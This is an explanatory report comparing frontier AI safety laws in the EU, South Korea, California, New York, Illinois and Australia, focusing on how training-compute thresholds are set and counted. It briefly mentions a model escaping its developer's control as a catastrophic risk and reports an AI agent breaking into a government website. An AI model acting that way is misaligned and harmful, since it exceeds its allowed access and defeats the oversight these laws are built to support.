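# Frontier AI safety assurance rules: who is covered, what they must do, and who bears the cost

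## What are frontier AI safety assurance rules, and where do they apply?

Frontier AI safety assurance rules are laws that require companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models to look for severe dangers in those models, reduce them, and give outsiders evidence that they have done so. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such rules since 2024, and Australia announced plans for a law in November 2026. Legislators meant the rules to cover only a few companies, on the theory that the most serious risks come from a small number of very large models. It is less clear whether everyone else avoids the cost.

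A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question. A model that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary, but legislators need a definition stable enough to put into law. Most have based theirs mainly on training compute.

A developer trains a model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. California and South Korea both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take almost four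 months of continuous work to reach it. People often mistake this total for a speed, because engineers also write "FLOPS" for operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contains this mistake. Deciding which operations to count is harder than the definition suggests.

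Safety assurance comes from older branches of engineering, where the builder of an aircraft or a reactor has to show a regulator that it is safe enough. For AI, it means assessing and reducing a model's risks and giving others evidence of both. CSIS found the same four measures in all nine frameworks: a written safety framework, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, steps to reduce the danger, and publication of that safety framework, often with redactions. The evidence comes mainly from the developer. Of the three American statutes, only Illinois's requires evaluation by an outside party.

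The laws also differ over which dangers they cover. The American laws address catastrophic risk, which they define by many casualties or very large damage. California sets the threshold at death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The European Union also covers harms to society at large, such as mass manipulation and violations of rights, and South Korea's law also covers fundamental rights.

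### Rules for the maker and rules for the use

A legislature can regulate the use of AI or its development. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants may treat them unfairly whatever the software's size, so a rule on hiring applies to the employer and to the firm that supplied the tool. Rules on software that reads X-rays work in much the same way. A rule for the maker applies earlier, when a company trains a model, and it covers that company whether the model is used in a hospital, in a bank or only on the company's own machines.

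South Korea's AI Basic Act contains both sorts of rule. High-impact AI is AI used in one of ten sensitive fields. *PUBLICATION OF DRAFT PUBLIC NOTICES AND GUIDELINES UNDER THE FRAMEWORK ACT* (2025), a client note from the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, lists the fields, which include energy, drinking water, medical devices, criminal investigation, transport, hiring, credit screening and student assessment. An operator checks whether its system belongs to one of these fields, then how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. Training compute is not part of this assessment. For high-performance AI, the common name for systems under Article 32 of the Act, the test begins with the amount of compute, and the field is irrelevant. A small model that screens job applicants can therefore be high-impact AI without falling under Article 32. A company that trains a very large model and also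 sells a hiring tool built on it may have both sets of duties.

The argument for regulating a model's developer is that a fault in one model can affect many products. A single language model can be part of hundreds of different systems, from translation software to chatbots, according to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a comment that the Business Software Alliance filed with the Korean government on behalf of members such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. In *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a report for the news site ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026) writes that the EU wants developers to manage risk while they are still building a general-purpose model, because its problems can spread to many services.

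However, developers often cannot see how their models are used. A developer may never learn of an accident at a customer's site unless the customer reports it, and BSA argues that each company should answer only for risks it can know about and control. This is a reasonable argument against making developers responsible for everything downstream, but it does not apply to dangers that a developer can test for in its own laboratory, such as whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon.

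According to BSA, neither the Korean Act nor the draft rules under it settle whether the Article 32 duties apply to a model or to a system, meaning a product that combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use. Article 32's test includes both compute, which is a property of a model, and a risk of broad harm to life and rights, which depends at least partly on how people use the model.

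Korea and the EU both use compute thresholds to regulate AI. The EU AI Act uses one for its tier of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its name for the most capable models, and also regulates applications such as recruitment and law enforcement. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), a Korea Herald report from the day Korea's Act took effect, contrasts Korea's technical threshold with a European approach based on applications. This common contrast leaves out the EU's compute-based tier.

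### From voluntary promises to binding law

Companies made voluntary safety commitments before most of them had legal duties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers (20, by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the severe risks of their models, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No authority could enforce the commitments. CSIS ranks them among the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, probably because the text was negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

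California tried to introduce much stricter rules in the same year. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training a covered model and to build in a way to shut it down completely. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that follows technology law, lists the other contentious provisions: yearly audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill would also have placed duties on firms that rent out computing power. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies.

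Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a report from a group of experts. The report, delivered in June 2025, emphasized transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took the same approach. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the mandatory audits, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, notify the state of serious incidents and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

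New York's legislature passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An early version required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept an outside audit requirement in SB 315, which won approval in 2026. Congress has passed no comparable law, and a federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

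Binding law had arrived sooner elsewhere. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Jie reports that when South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026, officials there called its safety obligations for frontier AI a world first. That is true only if the comparison is limited to individual countries, since the EU's duties had already applied for nearly six months and California's for three weeks.

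According to CSIS, the most demanding American proposals failed, and the modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a model framework while states were debating their bills, and recommended that legislators apply it only to the largest developers. If the statutes mostly codify existing practice, complying should cost covered developers fairly little. The statutes are also unlikely to greatly change the behaviour of companies that already had a framework, except that these companies can no longer quietly abandon it.

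### The four layers of South Korean law

The Korean rules have four layers: an Act, an Enforcement Decree, a public notice and a set of guidelines. Only some of these are legally binding.

The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, is the top layer. Article 32 requires the operator of a covered system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to maintain a risk management system that can detect and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the threshold to the Enforcement Decree, a government order that took effect together with the Act, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Under the Decree, a system is covered if it meets all three conditions: its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and it threatens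 broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The Act and the Decree are both binding law.

Neither of them explains in detail how operators should comply. Article 32(3) of the Act delegates that to a public notice issued by the ministry, so the notice will bind operators once it is final. The ministry released a first draft in September 2025 and was consulting on a draft again in August 2026. The two versions differ on points that matter to developers, including the deadlines for reporting incidents.

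There is no public sign that the ministry has adopted the notice since then. 김's account of the Korean rules in mid-November 2026 relied only on the Act and the Decree. The notice was most likely still a draft in early December 2026, but this evidence is weak because a ministry can issue a notice without much publicity.

The ministry released its safety assurance guidelines, the bottom layer of the rules, on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect and before the layer above them was in place. An earlier draft had been open for comment for about four months. The guidelines cover how an operator determines whether Article 32 applies and who is responsible, how it should identify, evaluate and reduce foreseeable risks, how it should monitor a system and handle an incident, and how it files its results. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication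 Technology adopted guidelines on AI*, describes them as a reference to help operators comply with the law, and says the ministry may revise them as the law, the technology or the risks change. A company does not break the law merely by departing from the guidelines.

According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's note on the 2025 drafts, the guidelines were meant to turn the notice into methods, examples and forms. But the notice they elaborate is not yet final, so a covered developer has a binding duty with only advice on how to meet it.

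BSA still wants the ministry to wait. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group on reform of the Act, which includes BSA. BSA expects the group to ask whether compute is still the right measure, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should carry them. A notice issued now might require companies to build procedures that they would soon have to rebuild. BSA's members include companies that could come under Article 32, so its preference for delay is unsurprising. But its complaint that the draft notice doesn't explain how it relates to the existing guidelines is fair. Delay would also prolong the period in which nobody can tell with confidence what compliance requires.

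The Act itself may also change. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One of them, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would allow the state to designate and manage individual AI models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. The EU already has a similar power.

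The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time, according to the US International Trade Administration, it will generally refrain from investigations and fines except where there is serious social harm, such as loss of life. The duties have been law since January 2026, but an operator that neglected them would probably have faced no penalty so far.

### The instruments compared

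The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | Date of effect | Threshold | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Act and Decree binding; notice apparently still a draft; guidelines advisory | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year | At least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, serious harm | Ministry of Science and ICT |
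| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding; Code voluntary | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP; designation of smaller models possible | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California: SB 53 | Binding statute | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Office of Emergency Services for incident reports; Attorney General for penalties |
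| New York: RAISE Act | Binding statute | 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Binding statute | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | State government, with compulsory third-party evaluation |
| Australia: plan of November 2026 | Announcement only | Not yet set | Not yet set | New regulator planned |

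Law firms' summaries disagree about which of Illinois's duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028, so a developer should rely on the statute itself. Older descriptions of the New York law can also mislead, because the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, whereas coverage now depends on revenue. 김 reports that New York has already begun to register the companies the law will cover, ahead of its start in 2027.

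The EU's Code of Practice carries more weight than the word "voluntary" in the table suggests. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. South Korea's AI Safety Institute points out in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), which announces its Korean guide to the Code, that a developer that ignores the Code may have a harder time proving compliance by other means. South Korea's own guidelines serve a similar purpose, but they come from the ministry that will receive developers' filings.

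The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of South Korea's and California's, and the Commission can add models below it. The EU also has a longer list of harms. CSIS therefore concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more risks than any American state law.

Australia's entry is nearly empty because the government has announced little beyond its intentions. It plans to require independent evaluation and incident reports from frontier AI companies and to create a dedicated regulator, and will set the criteria and timetable later. 김 reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, had broken into a government website. The government considered the disclosure inadequate. The incident prompted its plan for the law, which it published with a review recommending compulsory incident reports.

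These rules can apply to a company wherever it is headquartered. Australia intends to apply its law to any frontier developer that wants to do business there. The Korean Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, and it requires some foreign operators to appoint a domestic agent. A developer in San Francisco that crosses every threshold and sells its model in New York, Paris and Seoul will have four sets of duties from 2027, before Illinois and Australia add theirs.

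## How is training compute counted against a threshold?

To apply a compute threshold, a developer must decide which operations count as training and how to estimate their total. For a model near the threshold, these decisions can determine whether the law applies. Officials, at least in Europe, have published a good deal about how to count training compute, but much less about why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

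### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure was a placeholder until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, and no publicly known model had reached it then. When ABC News published *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the reporting requirement was in effect and California was considering the same number for stricter rules, in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York still used the 10^26 threshold in laws they enacted that year.

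South Korea borrowed its threshold of 10^26 from other jurisdictions. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes the choice to regulatory trends abroad, such as the American standard, and to advances in AI technology. An attachment cites both the EU's threshold and California's. The ministry did not say why it preferred the higher figure, but it described the Decree as a whole as promoting the industry with the minimum necessary regulation, and a higher threshold suits that aim.

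The EU's 10^25 threshold also dates from 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that lawmakers considered cumulative compute a relevant metric for identifying such models. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, compute is also practical to use because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and how well it tracks danger is a separate question.

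None of these explanations derives 10^25 or 10^26 from evidence about where serious risk begins. The Commission did publish calculations for a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the result depends on which models it chose to examine. It estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and the estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value during its public consultation. It then dropped several examples that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

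The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and in a set of questions and answers it mentions additional thresholds as another option. Its research service commissioned an outside study of the subject, *Training Compute Thresholds*, from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a comment for the news service MLex, experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, seems to have left the figure unchanged, since the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change to it.

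### Estimating the total

According to Baker Botts, the draft South Korean guidelines of September 2025 offered several ways to measure cumulative compute: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. Theoretical estimation uses the model's design and the amount of training data. Hardware logs record which chips ran and for how long. Empirical or statistical estimation is presumably for cases where the information needed for the other two methods is incomplete. A developer might measure a sample of training steps and scale the result up, or compare its model with similar ones whose compute it knows. The EU guidelines let developers choose any method that is accurate enough, and describe two: an "architecture-based approach", which corresponds to theoretical estimation, and a "hardware-based approach", which corresponds to the use of logs.

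For a typical large language model, the theoretical estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more operations per parameter.

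The Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, meaning models that use every parameter on every token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters on each token. For these, P should be the number of parameters active on each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion on each token, putting 2 trillion into the formula makes the answer five times too high.

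The formula also leaves out operations that depend on the model's context, which is the amount of text it considers at once. The guidelines treat these as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues (2020), the guidelines' source for the formula, compare the context with the width of the model's internal layers, which is far smaller than its parameter count. Training on very long documents can therefore add noticeably more compute than the guidelines suggest.

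Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost ten times the EU threshold and 4% below the South Korean and Californian ones. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. If this stage adds 10% to the compute, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, above all three thresholds. For this model, that 10% is enough compute to write roughly 3 trillion tokens and then learn from them.

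The hardware estimate needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and L is the running time in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40%. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. They pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than six days and reach 10^26 after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

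Calculating compute from chip-hours requires a good figure for utilisation. If the 50,000 chips had run at 30% instead of 40%, the same 58 days would have produced only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model is trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at half their peak speed, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation must also use the peak speed for the right precision, because many chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to less precise numbers saves time and money without lowering its total.

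The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, provided the developer documents its assumptions and uncertainties. The invented model's true compute before reinforcement learning could therefore be anywhere between about 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but California's threshold of 10^26 falls near the middle of it. California's statute sets no margin of error, so a developer there would have to decide for itself how to treat an estimate just below the threshold.

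### What goes into the count

Under the EU guidelines, the developer of a model that might carry systemic risk should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. California's shorter statutory definition covers integer as well as floating-point operations, and includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. South Korea's draft notice, in the version BSA discussed in August 2026, includes all training-related operations, such as data preprocessing and fine-tuning. The table compares these rules.

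| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | South Korea's draft notice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the main training run | Included | Included | Included |
| Data preparation | Not named, but probably within the general rule | Included by name | Not named |
| Synthetic data, meaning text or other data written by a model | Included if the data is private, even for discarded samples; excluded if the data is public | Unclear | Not named |
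| Fine-tuning | Included | Included by name | Included by name |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, apart from training a separate reward model | Probably included as training-related | Included by name |
| Discarded runs | Excluded if they only taught the staff something | Developer may exclude them if they did not materially improve performance | Not named |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Unclear | Not named |

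Such rules can matter a great deal when developers train on synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. However, if the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the developer may leave out the compute used to generate it, because the Commission says such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

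Read literally, this exception could let a developer bring a model back below the EU threshold without changing the model. This could happen with distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model generates 15 trillion tokens to train a 30-billion-parameter student. Training the student takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Generating the tokens takes another 1.2 × 10^25, at about two operations per parameter per token, which brings the student's total above the threshold. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model. If the developer published the tokens, the compute used to generate them would be excluded too, and the total would fall back below the threshold.

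Under the EU guidelines, compute spent on abandoned work counts only if something from that work ends up in the model. A failed experiment whose results are thrown away does not count. If engineers stop a run halfway and later restart from its saved weights, they must include the compute used to produce those weights. The same rule applies to a model made by merging the weights of several others. Recomputing intermediate results to save memory does not count, so a developer that uses the hardware method must subtract those operations. The formula based on parameters and tokens already excludes them.

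It is harder to tell which compute counts in reinforcement learning. This stage often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the reward model but do not mention the compute used to run it. The general rule would probably include that compute because the scores shape the final model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, such gaps will affect more of the total. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

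### South Korea's exclusion for compute that did not help

The South Korean draft notice has no comparable list, but it lets a developer exclude compute that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a material contribution, and asks the ministry to specify what qualifies. The exclusion can only reduce a developer's total, but a company cannot rely on it without knowing whether the ministry will accept its reading. BSA also points out that companies routinely fine-tune and further train models, and need to know when this could bring them under Article 32.

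The wording could decide whether Article 32 applies to the invented model. Before reinforcement learning, its total was 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose 2 trillion of its 40 trillion training tokens were synthetic, the best tenth of 20 trillion that the developer generated with another model of the same size. Generating all 20 trillion took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all of that compute, as the EU guidelines require for private data, brings the total to 1.12 × 10^26. The developer could tell the South Korean ministry that the 18 trillion discarded tokens contributed nothing to the model's performance. Without them, the total is 9.76 × 10^25 and Article 32 does not apply. The ministry could reply, as the Commission has, that the developer had to produce the bad samples to find the good ones. The clause that BSA quotes does not specify whether discarded tokens count, or even whether generating synthetic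 data is a training-related operation.

"Performance" is also ambiguous. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons may leave its scores on ordinary tests unchanged, or lower them slightly. A developer might argue that it can exclude the compute used for this training, even though the training changed the model's parameters. The EU guidelines prevent that argument by including any compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Because the South Korean exclusion is optional, two companies with identical training runs could report different totals.

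There is good reason for some exclusion of this kind, because large developers run many experiments that fail, and counting them would make a model look more heavily trained than it was. A list of examples like the Commission's would cover most of these cases and leave less to argue about. It would also help developers plan, since they can often tell in advance that a run is a test or an experiment, but can only measure an improvement in performance afterwards.

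### When the count is due and who receives it

In the EU, the developer must first estimate training compute before the main pretraining run begins. The Commission reasons that companies allocate compute in advance and so can know whether a model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, within two weeks. In the worked example, 50,000 chips would take almost six days to reach 10^25, so the notice could arrive before the model crosses the threshold. The developer must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it, including any approximations.

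A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute. If it extends the training or adds more reinforcement learning than planned, the two weeks start when it knows that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. The guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the start of pretraining, including work after release, as part of the same model's life, and call for monitoring throughout. This is somewhat broader than the recital they rely on, an explanatory passage in the AI Act that refers to activities to improve a model before deployment. A developer that keeps training a released model should probably keep adding to the total, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. If a different company does the further training, it normally becomes responsible as a provider only when it uses more than a third of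 the original model's compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

For models already in training or being planned on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks of that date. It could not punish anyone for missing the deadline during the first year, but it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. If a developer fails to notify it about a model above the threshold, the Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative.

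These instructions come from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's download page dates the guidelines 18 July 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have revised them since. Mayer Brown's summary could suggest a revision, because it dates them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But it describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, so its July date probably has the wrong year.

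In South Korea, a covered developer reports to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft guidelines covered when to assess cumulative compute and which components to include. Under the draft notice of September 2025, a developer would have had three months to file its first safety results, starting from what Baker Botts calls "confirmation", presumably that the rules apply to the system. The EU allows much less time, but its first notice is also much smaller and mainly concerns the compute estimate.

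California's SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. As in the EU, coverage can begin before training compute reaches the threshold. But SB 53 does not require the company to notify the state that it has crossed the threshold or to submit its calculation.

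## Which other tests narrow the group, and how many developers remain?

A developer that crosses a compute threshold may still fall outside a frontier law, or come under only part of it, because most of these laws combine compute with other tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists other tests that legislators could use: measures of capability, the context in which a company deploys the model, and "epistemic elements", presumably tests of what a developer or regulator knows about the model. South Korea considers the technology and the harm it could do, the American states consider the developer's revenue, and the EU can consider capability and reach. Few developers remain in any of these jurisdictions, and in South Korea there may be none.

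### South Korea's three conditions

To come under Article 32, a system must meet a compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad, serious harm. Only the compute condition is defined by a number.

The state-of-the-art condition should let older models drop out of the law. A model that led the field in 2026 may be unremarkable by 2029, although its training compute will still be above 10^26. But the ministry needs a way to measure how far a model is behind the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, requires a frontier model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Either definition would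 make the Korean condition measurable, but a developer would have to keep comparing its model with its rivals' models.

The risk condition is harder to apply because a developer must judge whether its model threatens broad and serious harm before it knows whether the law requires it to assess the model's risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if dangerous properties trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. South Korea's condition has this weakness, since a company that never tests for dangerous capabilities can more easily say it knows of none.

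According to Jie, the South Korean government believed in January 2026 that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. Compute alone can't easily explain this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the American company xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. The government may have distrusted such outside estimates, or decided that existing models failed another condition. The risk condition is the likelier reason, since some model is always the state of the art. The government's view implies that Article 32 applied to no one when it took effect.

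Developers can't tell from this how close they are to being covered. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a July overview for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Lee (2026) wrote that the standard for high-performance AI was still unclear. South Korea's human rights commission had also warned that the Decree's lack of clarity would probably produce gaps and loopholes.

### Revenue in the American laws

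California, New York and Illinois all divide developers into two tiers, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows the same thresholds in all three. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

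Developers in the lower tier still have several duties. According to Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and, in California, may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns.

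Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois also require them to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, and Illinois adds a yearly audit. In California, as Gluck describes the statute, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident. The provision does not mention smaller developers, so the state may have little power to enforce their duties.

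The revenue test counts revenue from any business, not only AI, so a large carmaker that trained a frontier model would be in the upper tier from the start. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates. The statute, New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A cloud company that holds a minority stake in a start-up but doesn't control it is therefore not an affiliate, and its revenue doesn't count. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company could raise several billion dollars, spend it on training and remain in the lower tier until its sales passed the threshold.

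This is a drawback of shielding start-ups, which was one of the purposes of the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, considered tests based on the developer, the cost of development, the model and its impact. It discussed revenue and head count as ways to spare small firms. The tests may still change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, still lists which companies to cover among the main design decisions. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, whereas New York's regulator can make rules itself.

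New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities when they do academic research.

### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does, so the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can try to rebut the presumption.

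The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could designate a small model this way if it performs unusually well or if a large part of European industry relies on it.

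A developer that notifies the Commission about a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties remain. If the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. American developers have no comparable procedure. A model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of how harmless it seems.

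The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code of Practice's safety chapter asked the Commission for a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption, in the July 2025 statement that opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They expected the threshold to capture many models that were no longer among the most advanced. They also suggested raising the threshold, adding tests other than compute, or announcing that enforcement would concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. Without one of these changes, developers of increasingly ordinary models would each have to persuade the Commission.

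### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, a technology policy researcher, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, propose entity-based regulation, in which a feature of the company triggers the law. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose a different sum, or count only spending on compute.

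One of their reasons is that it is hard to decide what counts as training compute. States with the same nominal threshold could count compute differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Developers would have an incentive to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time investigating how they did it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to be covered. They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug company can't usually make a pill riskier after shipping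 it. But they supervise the bank itself, because a failure inside it can make a sound financial product dangerous overnight.

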